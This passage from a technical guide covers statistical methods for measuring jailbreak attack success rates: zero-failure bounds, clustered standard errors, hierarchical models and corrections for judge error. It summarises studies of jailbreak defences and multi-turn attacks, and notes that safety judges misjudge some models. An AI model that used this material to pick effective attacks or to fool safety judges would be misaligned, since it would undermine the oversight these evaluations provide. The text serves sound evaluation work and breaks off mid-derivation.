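The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For a sample of 30, it gives an upper limit of 10% instead of the exact 9.5%.

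For 400 requests with no failures, the bound is 0.75%. If the suite has ten harm categories of 40 requests each, the bound for each category is much higher, at 7.2%. A model that complied with one fraud request in 15 would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 40 fraud requests.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. For example, averaging the ten category bounds gives 7.2% for the whole suite, while pooling the data gives 0.75%. The average is so much higher because all ten rates are very unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. But if the developer claims that *every* category is below 7.2%, the confidence in that joint claim could be as low as 60%, because each of the ten bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong. Keeping the joint confidence at 95%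 requires raising each category's bound to about 12.4%.

The denominator also has to include only cases where the outcome being measured could occur. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested an automatic checker for the work of AI agents on 271 deliberately altered cases, 209 of them defective, and the checker wrongly accepted none of the defective ones. An earlier version of the paper divided by all 271 and put the upper limit of the confidence interval at 1.4%. Only a defective case can be wrongly accepted, so the denominator should be 209, which gives a limit of 1.8%. An evaluator who mixes harmless prompts into a test suite could easily make the same mistake by counting them in an attack success rate.

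### How many requests a low bound takes

The formula also works in reverse. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs:

| Failures allowed | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no failures. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), which tests security software for AI agents, used 10,000 trials per condition so that zero false alarms would give a Wilson upper limit of about 0.04%.

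A larger test can be better than the smallest one because a good model is less likely to fail it by bad luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well below the 1% limit, has a 74% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 299 requests, and a 92% chance of passing one that allows one failure in 473. The developer has to choose the test beforehand. If the developer starts with 299 requests and extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, hoping for no more, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time overall instead of 5%. Anytime-valid methods allow repeated looks at the results as they accumulate, and *Bounded Loops* warns against confusing these methods with the ordinary bound.

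### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The developer could report an upper limit of 0.75%, 0.92% or 0.95% for the same 400 refusals. The 0.75% limit is one-sided, so it allows the full 5% chance of error for true rates above the limit. The other two limits come from two-sided intervals, which in principle allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

A one-sided bound suits the claim that a failure rate is below some limit, because a lower true rate would not undermine the claim. A two-sided interval is better for describing a rate, especially alongside others. If a developer plans to report two-sided intervals but switches to a one-sided bound only after seeing zero failures, coverage can fall to about 94% with Clopper-Pearson limits. That loss is small, but the switch also exaggerates the gap between the best results and the rest of the table, so the report should state which type of bound it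 uses.

### Choosing a prior when failures are rare

The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors hardly matters with 28 failures, but it matters a lot with none. For 0 of 400, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.74% under the uniform prior and 0.48% under the Jeffreys prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that moving further towards $\text{Beta}(0,0)$ can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. Statisticians call all of these priors noninformative, so an analyst can't claim to be objective just by picking one. The uniform prior also assigns a 50% probability to failure rates above one half, which is implausible for a carefully trained model.

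Winkler and colleagues would include prior knowledge in the calculation. In one of their examples, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for medical scans, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that record reduces the limit to 0.11%.

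A model developer could similarly choose $\text{Beta}(1, 99)$ if earlier versions failed about 1% of the time. This lowers the limit for 0 of 400 from 0.75% to 0.60%, the same limit as for 499 requests with no failures. The prior therefore has the same effect as 99 additional tests without a failure, which the developer never ran. This might be reasonable if little has changed since the earlier versions, but a new training method could introduce new weaknesses. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors partly because they want the results rather than prior opinions to determine the error bars. For a published safety claim, where the developer has an interest in a low number, the exact bound or a uniform prior is the safer choice. The developer can also report the limit from an informative prior, with a justification for that prior.

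Winkler and colleagues also explain how a cautious bound can lead people to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. If the false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% they calculated from their best estimate of the rate. Someone who used an upper limit for a misuse monitor's false-alarm rate would likewise be too quick to dismiss its alarms.

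### Intervals in a published jailbreak study

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models, first with no defence and then with several defences. The table shows five of the comparisons, with Wilson intervals in brackets. SmoothLLM adds random typing errors to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some of the words and has the model fill them in. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on the rest.

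| Model and defence | Successes without defence | Successes with defence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, SmoothLLM | 24 (17% to 33%) | 38 (29% to 48%) | 0.03 |
| Phi-4, Self-Denoised | 24 (17% to 33%) | 36 (27% to 46%) | 0.064 |
| Granite, SmoothLLM | 56 (46% to 65%) | 49 (39% to 59%) | 0.32 |
| Granite, Self-Denoised | 56 (46% to 65%) | 28 (20% to 37%) | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek, Erase-and-Check | 0 (0% to 4%) | 11 (6% to 19%) | below 0.001 |

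Pratap and colleagues emphasise the first row as evidence that a defence can make a model less safe. But they compared 30 combinations of model and defence, so a p-value of 0.03 wouldn't be surprising by luck alone. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0017. Only the last two rows have p-values below that. Pratap and colleagues reported the first four p-values, and the last comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. None of the tests takes into account that both conditions had the same prompts. Granite's improvement looks reliable. Software errors stopped 43 of the 600 Self-Denoised runs, but the difference would still meet the corrected threshold even if all 43 were Granite runs and the rate in its remaining runs was still 28%.

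The DeepSeek row is harder to interpret because a filter that only blocks prompts shouldn't increase the number of successful attacks. Something else probably changed between the two sets of runs. The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the increase, but it doesn't show what changed.

Without a defence, four of the six models, including DeepSeek, complied with none of the 100 prompts. This puts a one-sided upper bound of 3.0% on the compliance rate of each of the four for similar prompts. When Pratap and colleagues used attacks that split a request over four turns of conversation, DeepSeek complied in 75.7% of 1,000 conversations.

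## Allowing for related prompts and repeated samples

The developer has now sent each version of the model 8,000 prompts, made up of 400 harmful requests in 20 attack variants each. Suppose the new version complied with 1,200 of them, an average ASR of 15%. The formula for independent outcomes gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 14.2% to 15.8%. That interval is far too narrow as a range for other requests like these 400. If a role-play prompt gets the model to explain how to forge a document, a translated version of the same request is more likely than usual to work as well, so the 20 results for each request partly repeat each other. Statisticians use the term "cluster" for a group of results that tend to agree.

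### The design effect

Suppose there are $c$ clusters of $m$ items, or $N = cm$ items in all. Each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation $r$. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $N^2$. There are $N$ variances. Each item also has $m-1$ partners in its cluster, and each partner adds a covariance of $r\sigma^2$. Items in different clusters add nothing. So

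$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(m-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With 20 variants per request and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 8,000 responses carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, and the interval becomes 13.0% to 17.0%.

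A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. At an average ASR of 15%, it means that if one variant of a request succeeds, another variant of that request succeeds about 40% of the time. The effective sample size depends heavily on this number:

| Correlation within a request | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2,759 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 1,194 |
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 645 |
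| 1 | 20 | 400 |

Adding variants soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 variants to 40 raises the effective sample size only from 1,194 to 1,260, and no number of variants can raise it above $400/0.3$, or 1,333. Doubling the number of requests instead would raise it to 2,388. (More variants may still be worth writing in order to find attacks that work.)

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

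In practice the developer doesn't know the correlation and has to estimate its effect from the data. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists have long used:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the result for item $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average, and SE is the ordinary standard error. The product of two results' deviations from $\bar s$ is positive when both results are above average or both are below, so agreement within clusters makes the standard error larger. When all the clusters are the same size, the developer can get the same answer more simply by working out each request's success rate over its 20 variants, taking the standard deviation of those 400 rates, and dividing by $\sqrt{400}$.

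Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests of ability:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage. MGSM is the closest to a set of attack variants, because it has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 within a problem. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore plausible for attack variants, but it is only a guess, since a jailbreak changes a prompt in more ways than translation does.

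The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The software draws 400 requests at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all 20 results each time it draws a request, then calculates the ASR. After repeating this thousands of times, it takes the middle 95% of the ASRs as the interval. An ordinary bootstrap that drew from the 8,000 results individually would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

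Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this method to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Two of his three question sets have 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and he resampled whole questions 10,000 times. To check the procedure, he collected two independent sets of responses from each of 40 model configurations and compared each configuration with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero, and 3 of 120 did. Any evaluator can easily copy this check, but it only tests whether the intervals allow properly for randomness in the responses, because both sets of responses come from the same questions.

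Clustering sometimes makes little difference to the interval. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 3,738 conversations from five test suites, two of which apply five attack families to the same requests. It used a plain Wilson interval for each suite, which ignores the repeated requests, but a bootstrap clustered by request for the average over the five suites. For the undefended Llama model, the clustered interval is ±1.8 points, about the same as the result of combining the five separate intervals as if every conversation were independent. Perhaps success depended more on the attack than on the request. An evaluator can't know whether clustering matters without doing the clustered calculation, so it should be the default whenever requests recur.

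### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is estimated from the spread between clusters, so it is unreliable when there are few clusters, even in a large test. If the developer's 400 requests fall into ten harm categories and the claim is about new categories of harm, the categories are the clusters, and there are only ten.

If the clusters are equal in size and their averages follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval from Miller's formula with the usual multiplier of 1.96 contains the true average about 90% of the time with ten clusters and 85% with five. In this simple case, the interval can be corrected by multiplying the squared standard error by $c/(c-1)$, where $c$ is the number of clusters, and replacing 1.96 with the value from the t distribution, 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five. The cluster bootstrap has the same problem, and with five clusters it has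 only 126 different resamples to draw from.

Rare failures cause a similar problem even with 400 clusters. If all the failures come from three requests, the interval depends almost entirely on those three, and if there are no failures at all, both methods give an interval of 0% to 0%. In that case, the developer can treat the request as the unit and apply the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the share of similar requests for which at least one of these variants would succeed. The average ASR can't be higher than that share, so the bound applies to it too.

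### Generalising to new variants

Clustering by request accounts for the choice of requests but not for the choice of variants. The developer's results form a grid, with 400 rows for the requests and 20 columns for the variants, and every request faced the same 20 variants. Statisticians describe such groupings as crossed. If the claim concerns only these 20 variants, clustering by row is enough. If it extends to other variants of the same kinds, the columns are a sample as well, and the variance of the average is roughly

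$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{variant}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nV},$$

for $n$ requests and $V$ variants. The last term covers the randomness of responses and cases where a variant works unusually well on a particular request.

Adding requests does not reduce the middle term. Suppose the success rates of the variants have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 variants, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 2.2 points, and the interval for the ASR widens to roughly 10% to 20%. Testing 40,000 requests in the same 20 variants would barely narrow the interval.

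*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a more detailed version of this model that also includes judges and temperatures. In its safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals would be about two to three times as wide. Messing also ran a simulation with results from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of model answers, and scored the answers with one judge and one wording of its instructions. The usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000. More data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording, but did not move its centre closer to the average over all judges and wordings.

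Messing's safety example uses 141 responses from four models to prompts from the AILuminate safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while asking the same judge again about the same response accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost of the original design.

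These shares depend heavily on which variants the evaluator includes. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the wording of the prompt explained 2.7% of the variance. He had excluded a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

Messing excluded that wording because the variance formula assumes that the variants are interchangeable versions of one test. Paraphrases may be interchangeable, but attack variants usually aren't. Role-play and encoding exploit different weaknesses, and the developer's 20 variants are not a random sample of all attacks. A variance estimated from 20 role-play templates may give a fair idea of how another role-play template will do, but not of how a new attack family will. For a mixed set, the developer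 can limit the claim to the 20 variants tested and report how much their success rates differ.

### More responses or more requests

Repeated responses to one request also form a cluster. As described earlier, the squared standard error for the wider population is $W/(nk) + B/n$, where $k$ is the number of responses per request, $W$ is the average variance within a request and $B$ is the variance between requests. This agrees with the design effect formula if the correlation is $r = B/(B+W)$.

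Two tests with the same average can have very different values of $W$ and $B$. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models answered questions about small tables of data, and in the other they judged whether an argument was logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, so new questions would help more there. On the logic task, the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again, so repeated responses would help more.

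Repeated responses reduce only the $W/(nk)$ term. Miller works through a case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $W$ is twice $B$. Compared with one response per question, two responses cut the total variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and an unlimited number would cut it by two thirds. Once $W/k$ is much smaller than $B$, further responses cost money but barely reduce the variance.

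If new requests cost nothing to write, one response to each is always the best use of a fixed number of responses. In the earlier example, where 80 of the 400 requests succeed half the time and the rest never do, collecting 4,000 responses as ten per request gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Sending 4,000 different requests once each gives 0.5. But someone has to write each new request and check it against the usage policy. Minimising the variance for a given budget leads to

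$$k = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new request}}{\text{cost of a response}}}.$$

In this example, $W$ is 0.05 and $B$ is 0.04. If a new request costs 20 times as much as collecting and judging a response, the best number of responses per request is 5.

Repeated responses are more valuable when comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's responses, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question cancels much of the data noise, leaving mostly prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each score around 50% need to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant in this kind of comparison. Averaging over many responses reduces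 this to between 2 and 4 points. Kaplan likewise found that randomness in the tested models caused most of the noise in his comparisons, while the classifier that scored the replies caused 2% to 16%. He concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. More responses to the same questions should also help.

Some evaluators run the whole test several times and report the spread of the scores. This spread measures prediction noise but not data noise, so the resulting interval applies only to that set of questions. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents whose leaderboard intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but Messing's intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, separate none.

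Lowering the temperature can also make results look more precise than they are. Suppose a model complies 30% of the time with 100 of the 400 requests and never with the rest. Its expected ASR is 7.5%. If greedy decoding always produced the likelier outcome, the measured ASR would be 0% on every run, which misrepresents how the model behaves in normal use. Miller shows that a lower temperature can also turn randomness within questions, which repeated responses would average out, into differences between questions, which remain however many responses are sampled. In his example where average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, greedy decoding triples the variance between questions. He recommends changing the temperature only to study the model at the new setting.

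Greedy decoding may not give the same response each time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. Pairs of responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Responses with different wording can still receive the same verdict.

### Requiring an attack to succeed more than once

That experiment appears in an appendix to *The Great Pretender*, in which Monteuuis and colleagues ask how consistently jailbreaks work. They ran four published attacks on five open-weight models and counted a prompt as a success only if a judge, one of two versions of Llama Guard, marked it as harmful in every one of a series of checks. According to their abstract, an attack's ASR can fall by up to 30 points when it must succeed more than once. In their main results, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when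 they increased the number of checks from one to ten. For PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another, it fell from 96% to 80%.

The cause was the judge. With the judge's temperature set to zero, the ASR after ten checks was identical to the ASR after one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a randomly sampled verdict can flip, but it provides little evidence about whether the target model would comply again.

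Monteuuis and colleagues describe the ASR from a single check as inflated, but this confuses two estimands. If prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of getting a harmful verdict, one check estimates the average of $p_i$. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten estimates the average of $p_i^{10}$, which is never larger. A prompt that gets a harmful verdict 90% of the time gets ten in a row only 35% of the time. The stricter figure suits an attacker who needs a prompt to work reliably, but a developer who worries about a single harmful answer has no reason to prefer it. An evaluator can reduce noise from the judge without changing the estimand by averaging the ten verdicts.

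The confidence intervals described earlier treat five seeds for each of 1,000 prompts as 5,000 independent trials. For an attack success rate of 80%, this gives a margin of error of about ±1.1 percentage points. If results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the correct margin would be ±1.9 points, and with perfect correlation it would be ±2.5 points.

That error is modest, but elsewhere the paper partly attributes a 50-point difference between seeds to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". Ten prompts with five seeds each give 50 results. If results from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would extend about 19 points either side, and allowing for having only ten clusters would widen it further. Readers can't judge the differences between attacks without knowing how many distinct prompts each result used. Evaluators should report the number of requests separately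 from the number of seeds or responses.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the overall rate, the differences between groups and the randomness within groups all at once. For the developer's grid, a standard form is

$$y_{iv} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{iv}), \qquad \ln\frac{p_{iv}}{1-p_{iv}} = \mu + a_i + b_v,$$

$$a_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_a^2), \qquad b_v \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_b^2).$$

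The outcome $y_{iv}$ is 1 if variant $v$ of request $i$ succeeds, which happens with probability $p_{iv}$. The logarithm, called the logit, converts this probability into a number that can take any value, so adding effects can't produce a probability below 0 or above 1. The effect $a_i$ is high for requests that the model complies with easily, and $b_v$ is high for effective variants. This is a generalised linear mixed model, which NIST recommends considering for AI evaluations. NIST also uses the estimated effects to find questions that are unexpectedly hard and may be faulty. In a safety test, a very high $a_i$ might similarly indicate that a request isn't actually harmful.

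Converting $\mu$ back to a probability gives the success rate for a typical request and variant, which can be far below the average ASR. If the logits have a standard deviation of 2 and the typical success rate is 2%, the average ASR is about 7%, because a minority of requests succeed much more often. To report an ASR, the developer has to average the probabilities over the whole distribution.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a software package and guide from the UK AI Security Institute, use Bayesian models of this kind. In a simple version for harm categories, category $j$ has $x_j$ failures in $n_j$ requests:

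$$x_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \text{logit}(p_j) = \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2).$$

The model starts with a prior for each of $\mu$ and $\tau$ and estimates both from all the categories together. It then sets each category's estimate between that category's observed rate and the overall rate, a method called partial pooling. The estimates for small categories move furthest toward the overall rate because their data are the least reliable.

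The arithmetic is easiest with a close relative of this model that uses a beta distribution. Suppose the overall failure rate is 7% and the true category rates have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The overall rate then counts as much as 40 requests would:

| Category result | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 3.5% |
| 8 of 40 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 10.7% |

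If the assumptions hold, these estimates are more accurate on average than the observed rates. A developer who uses them also avoids reporting a perfect or alarming score based on only five requests.

The main assumption behind pooling is that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that the developer has no reason beforehand to expect one to differ from the others in a particular direction. Safety training often breaks this assumption. If a model had safety training on biological weapons but none on fraud, pooling would make the fraud results look better than they should. It could also hide a real weakness in a small category, which the test is meant to find. The developer can include the difference in training as a predictor in the statistical model or leave the category out of the pool, and should show the raw counts in either case. The assumption that request effects follow a bell curve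 is also doubtful, since a model may refuse most requests every time and comply with a few almost every time.

Priors matter most in small datasets, where people most want to use these models. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that strongly favours values of $\tau$ below about 0.2. They had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, enough data to outweigh the prior, and the model estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. With ten categories of 40 harmful requests and a failure rate near 7%, the same prior would pull every category's estimate almost all the way to the overall rate. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a category's own results would get a weight of only about 3%. The developer should try several priors and check whether the conclusions change.

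*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap and two methods that ignore clustering. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. Priors and pooling would produce some of this stability even if the estimates were inaccurate. For the overall ASR on the developer's 400 requests, the clustered standard error is the better choice because it is simpler and assumes less. A hierarchical model is more useful for the individual harm categories, where 40 requests, or five, are too few to give a reliable rate.

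## Correcting for errors made by the automated judge

The intervals so far treat all the judge's verdicts as correct, but some of the 28 responses it flagged may be harmless, and some of the other 372 may be harmful. Two rates describe these errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless responses that it flags. A response is truly harmful if careful people applying the evaluator's success criterion would call it harmful.

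### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR and $q$ the share of responses that the judge flags on average. A share $\alpha$ of the responses are harmful, and the judge flags them at the true positive rate. The remaining $1-\alpha$ are harmless, and the judge flags them at the false positive rate. So

$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Solving for $\alpha$ and putting in the measured rate $\hat q$ gives a corrected estimate:

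$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\hat q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. Correcting the new version's measured 7% then gives $(0.07-0.02)/0.88$, or 5.7%. That is about 23 harmful responses in 400, of which the judge flagged 20 or 21. The other seven or eight flags were false alarms.

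False alarms matter more as the model gets safer. At a true ASR of 1%, this judge flags 2.9% of responses on average, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong. A model that never complied would still have a measured ASR of 2%. At high true rates, the judge underestimates ASR because it misses more harmful responses than it falsely flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which the two errors cancel, which is about 17% for this judge.

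Sending more prompts doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the true rate is 1% and the judge flags 2.9%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0% with 400 prompts and from 2.7% to 3.0% with 40,000. Neither interval contains 1%, and the larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

In practice the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the developer has 250 such responses from earlier tests. People found 50 of them harmful, of which the judge flagged 45, and 200 harmless, of which it flagged 4. These counts give the 90% and 2% used above, but they are themselves uncertain. With $n$ judged responses, $n_1$ harmful calibration responses and $n_0$ harmless ones, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

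$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + \hat\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}\right].$$

Lee and colleagues adjust this formula for small samples. Their 95% interval for the new version is 1.9% to 9.6%, compared with 4.9% to 9.9% for the uncorrected Wilson interval. In their simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

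A bootstrap can handle both problems at once for the 8,000 related prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether scientific reviewers had made similar comments, resampled whole papers 10,000 times. In each round, it also drew new values for the judge's error rates from the calibration counts. The developer can do the same but resample whole requests instead of papers.

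### How accurate judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority called 270 of them, or 45%, harmful. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which its developers trained for this job. The other three were small general-purpose chat models with a short set of grading instructions. Gao reports recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, and precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. His counts also give the two right-hand columns:

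| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3% |

The same responses would therefore have an ASR of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the instructions and used compressed versions of the models, so the results are weak evidence of how the best chat-model judges perform. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o with four published sets of instructions on 1,040 responses. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the responses harmful, and GPT-4o missed between 7 and 16 of them, depending on the instructions. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 and wrongly flagged 20 harmless responses, which gives a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 2.0%.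 The rates in the developer's example are therefore realistic for a good judge.

Gao recommends correcting for an over-flagging judge by multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision. This works fairly well on his data, where 53% times 0.835 gives 44% and the true rate is 45%. But precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful. If only 5% were harmful, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 20% of all responses at the same error rates, and its precision would drop to 24%. Multiplying by the old precision would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula would recover the 5%, because TPR and FPR don't depend on the share of harmful responses the way precision does.

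### Judge errors that differ between models

One judge can also treat two models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, yet it gives them measured ASRs of 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
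| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.46 |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.60 |

The judge misses more harmful responses from system A and wrongly flags more harmless responses from system B. Its overall accuracy is the same on both systems, but the difference in attack success rate (ASR) comes entirely from its errors.

Real judges make errors of this type. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In Wan and colleagues' data, the ASR of the GCG attack was 4.2% on a Llama 2 model and 5.0% on a Llama 3 model, according to human labels. With the HarmBench classifier, it was 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look much safer. The classifier missed 5 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses and 16 of Llama 3's 26. Most of the misses on Llama 3 were responses to misinformation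 requests, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look worse than Llama 2 instead, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. After a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates, it appeared to be 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR minus FPR), so when that difference is small, any mismatch in error rates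 has a larger effect on the result. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each model, along with the difference between the models and a confidence interval for it.

This was an extreme case, since for one judge TPR minus FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. A safety judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% would magnify mismatches far less. The developer still needs to check the judge separately on the old and new versions, especially if the update changed how the model declines requests.

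### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Sometimes the developer mainly needs to decide whether the true ASR is below a limit $L$, rather than estimate it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the null hypothesis that the ASR is at or above the limit, and approve the model only if the data reject that hypothesis. Their test combines a small set of human-labelled responses with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats the estimator behind this test as identical to Rogan-Gladen.

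Suppose the limit is 10% and the developer uses the same 250 calibration responses. The judge labels them as well, which gives the estimated TPR of 90% and FPR of 2%. The developer then converts the limit into the flagged rate that a model exactly at the limit would have:

$$L' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})L = 0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.10 = 10.8\%.$$

A flagged rate slightly below 10.8% could be luck, so the next step is to calculate how much the result might vary:

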